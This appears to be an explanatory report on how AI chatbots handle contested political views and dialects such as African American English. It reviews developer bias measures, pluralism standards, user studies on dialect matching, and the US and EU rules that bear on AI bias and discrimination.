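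A model could get a perfect score on Anthropic's main measure by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is good behaviour when users ask for persuasive essays, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a neutral question. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, gave many one-sided answers in The Washington Post's test. Anthropic separately measures how often responses mention opposing views, and Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%. A high score on this measure isn't always desirable either, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include opposing views.

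Another test is whether users find a model's answers slanted. Andrew Hall, a political economist who has studied these perceptions, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure them and adjust their models accordingly. Hall and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users. But a model that most users consider neutral may still leave out a view that few of them have heard.

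The two companies' tests share this weakness because both are built around disagreements between the American left and right. A model can pass without mentioning a view that neither side holds, such as one held by a small religious community.

### How the standards conflict

If 2% of a population holds a view on a contested question, each standard would require a model to express that view at a different rate.

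| Standard | How often the view appears |
|---|---|
| **Overton pluralism** | In every answer if it counts as reasonable, otherwise never |
| **Distributional pluralism** | In 2% of answers |
| **Steerable pluralism** | Whenever a user asks for it |
| **Even-handedness between two parties** | At any rate, including never, if neither party holds it |

Under distributional pluralism, a user who asks once is very unlikely to see a view held by about 2% of the population, and would have to ask 35 times to have a better than even chance. Steerable pluralism helps people who already know the view and can ask for it, but it won't introduce the view to anyone else.

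Overton pluralism makes a minority view visible to everybody, but may make it look as common or as well supported as its rivals. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they note that 2024 models were bad at this. The approach also needs space, because a model can't fit every reasonable view into a headline or a yes-or-no answer.

Standards for opinions can also conflict with standards for dialect. If many people in a population think AAE speakers are less intelligent, a model that matched the population's opinions would also rate them as less intelligent and fail the test of equal judgement. A model designed for steerable pluralism can fail the same test if it guesses people's values from their dialect and adapts its advice to fit.

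For most requests for advice, covering the reasonable views in one answer seems the best default, because each user sees only a few answers. But the developer then has to decide which views are reasonable.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and dropping those with too little support. Experts could decide instead, though they would find it hard to review every question that users might ask. A developer may then exclude some of the reasonable answers for reasons such as safety.

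A popularity threshold can remove the protection that Overton pluralism is meant to give minority views. With a threshold of 5%, a view held by 2% of people would never appear, so its supporters would do worse than under distributional pluralism. The choice of population matters as much as the threshold, since a view held by 2% of Americans could be the majority view in Egypt.

In practice, the companies that build the models make most of these decisions. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and to give the best case for "most viewpoints" when asked. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Neither company explains in its report how it decides that a consensus exists or that a viewpoint is legitimate. A developer could make these decisions easier to challenge by publishing which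 views it excludes on major topics and why, and by asking members of small groups what is missing.

Counting supporters is an especially bad method for settled facts. Suppose 10% of people believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. A model that matched population shares would tell one user in ten that the Sun goes round the Earth. This wouldn't usefully represent the minority, because its members also need accurate information. The model can still tell a pollster that 10% of people hold the belief without endorsing the belief itself.

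Sorensen and colleagues treat questions with a correct answer separately. They define a correct answer as one that can be conclusively verified, or one that the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. The second criterion is risky because nearly everyone can be wrong. For example, many people believe that African American English is simply bad English, and a model that repeated their view would present a prejudice as fact.

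Many questions combine facts and values. In a question about putting a parent in a nursing home, the cost and how residents fare are matters of fact, but how much a child owes a parent is a matter of values. A good answer would give the best available evidence on the facts and several views on the values. Developers should therefore classify the separate claims in an answer, not just its topic.

### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

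Chatbots already match some users' English more than others'. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and six other varieties and measured how much the replies changed with the variety. A score of 0 means the replies to the two versions of a request didn't differ, and 1 means they differed as much as the requests did. Five deployed chatbots scored between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling but no more than 0.009 for African American English (AAE). They scored higher for Nigerian Pidgin, from 0.116 to 0.502, so low prestige alone can't explain the result for AAE.

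Inability doesn't explain why models rarely reply in African American English (AAE). When Kou and colleagues told one open model, OLMo-2-7B, to reply in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default.

They also examined whether preference training makes matching replies more likely. After they adjusted for how likely each reply was beforehand, training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in all ten families of open models. The average difference was small, about 2% per token. They chose this analysis after registering their plans, and their planned analysis found a clear difference in only two families.

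Many AAE speakers don't want chatbots to match their dialect, even though equal treatment would seem to require matching AAE as readily as British spelling. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers and 487 people who use Queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI agent suggested answers in SAE for one video and in AAE or Queer slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

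African American English (AAE) speakers accepted slightly more suggestions from the Standard American English (SAE) agent (effect size 0.12). They also trusted it more (0.19), were more satisfied with it (0.20) and found it less frustrating (0.21). Their overall preference for it was stronger (0.44). Queer slang users had no significant preference. They found the SAE agent less frustrating but felt more connected to the agent that used slang. The abstract states that both groups relied more on the SAE agent, but the difference was not statistically significant for Queer slang users.

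The agent's poor imitation could explain part of this. GPT-4 wrote the AAE and slang suggestions in advance, and other participants checked them, but some people in the study found them forced. One called the AAE agent "a joke and not natural". Others objected to the idea of an agent using AAE, especially if its programmers weren't Black. The agent also used AAE whether or not the participant had written any, so the experiment tested uninvited imitation more than replies to people who wrote in AAE themselves. The main results cover only the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect or slang as intended.

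For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), researchers interviewed 13 Black Americans who use AI writing tools and watched them write a text message to a close friend in their natural style. ChatGPT then continued the message. One participant gave it "A for effort", while another compared it to the dialogue in 1970s films and found it "almost disrespectful". Two participants thought that tools able to converse in African American English would be more inclusive.

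Participants agreed more about comprehension. They were annoyed by software that "corrected" their words, such as changing "fleek" to "flake", and worried that children would conclude there is only one proper way to speak. Many also valued help with professional emails. The researchers recruited people through their own social networks, and 12 of the 13 were under 35, so the interviews can help explain why people hold these opinions but not how common they are.

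A larger survey supports letting users choose the dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how AI tools should write in seven situations. Most preferred either SAE or an option to switch between SAE and AAE. Respondents were more open to AAE in casual settings, and more willing to let a tool detect their dialect when completing text messages.

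Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge text from three models that had seen genuine examples of AAE. The judges rated the text as authentic as transcripts of real speech and did not consider it mocking. This suggests that better examples can fix much of the clumsiness, though they won't satisfy people who don't want a machine to use their dialect at all. Similarly, in a study by Oh and colleagues, native speakers who compared replies thought that heavy use of Irish or Scottish dialect was too informal for an AI model.

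Some of these preferences may come from prejudice that speakers have absorbed. One AAE speaker in Basoah and colleagues' study said the SAE agent "sounds like an intelligent being". Even so, developers have no good reason to override what users want for themselves. The most defensible default is for a model to understand AAE fully, reply in SAE, and switch when a user asks. Letting users choose also means the model doesn't have to guess anyone's dialect or race.

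For users who do choose a dialect, Kou and colleagues propose a way to avoid caricature. They train the model to use about as much dialect as the user's message does, penalising replies with too much or too little. For users who write in SAE, they penalise any dialect. In a small model, this made replies match users' dialect more closely, with no detectable rise in dialect for SAE users. Simply rewarding dialect did not work as well, and in one experiment it led to replies with up to nine times as many Singlish features as the user had written.

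### What the law requires

**US government purchasing.** On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers only language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

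That exception is broad. It lets a model write a partisan speech on request (steerable pluralism) and lets vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. A model that matched population shares would be harder to defend because it would sometimes present one party's opinion as its own.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. They must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users, and a way to report biased outputs. Asking for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts like Anthropic's, is optional, so an agency can buy a model without seeing any measure of its even-handedness. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by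 March 11, 2026, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since written its own contract language. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency then made some of the changes that industry groups had requested. The new language was due to take effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The agency issued it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so the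 terms could still change.

Neither the order nor OMB's guidance mentions dialect. A wrong answer to a question in AAE would seem to breach the requirement to be truthful, but OMB doesn't tell agencies to test for this. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objects to, which could make vendors reluctant to advertise work on prejudice against AAE. But the order also condemns racial discrimination, so vendors could reasonably describe the same work as preventing discrimination and improving accuracy.

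The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring dialect tests, but only for certain uses. It classes as high-risk software that screens job applicants and many systems used in education, lending and law enforcement. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to use data that are sufficiently representative of the people affected, and to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. A company that sells hiring software in Bavaria would therefore have good reason to test it on Bavarian dialect.

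These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Companies that make general-purpose models already have to document their training data and any methods they use to detect bias. The Act does not require those models to work equally well in every dialect or to represent political opinions in any particular proportion.

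US employment law doesn't list dialect as a protected characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, so if a model marked down an applicant for writing in African American English, the applicant would have to connect the dialect to one of these, most likely race. They could argue that the employer used dialect as a substitute for race, or they could argue disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job.

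In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order didn't repeal the law, so applicants can still sue. Results from matched pairs could support such a case, but the applicant would also need evidence about the employer's actual system. An employer could more easily defend requiring written SAE for an editing job than scoring applicants as less intelligent because of their dialect.

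In 1979, a federal judge ordered the school district in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to help teachers take account of African American English when teaching children to read. The judge relied on a law about language barriers in schools, which doesn't apply to employers or chatbots.

European law has a similar gap. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers racial and ethnic origin, so it might help someone whose dialect or accent marks them as Nigerian, but probably not a Bavarian. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions language, but it is addressed to EU institutions and to member states applying EU law, not to private employers.
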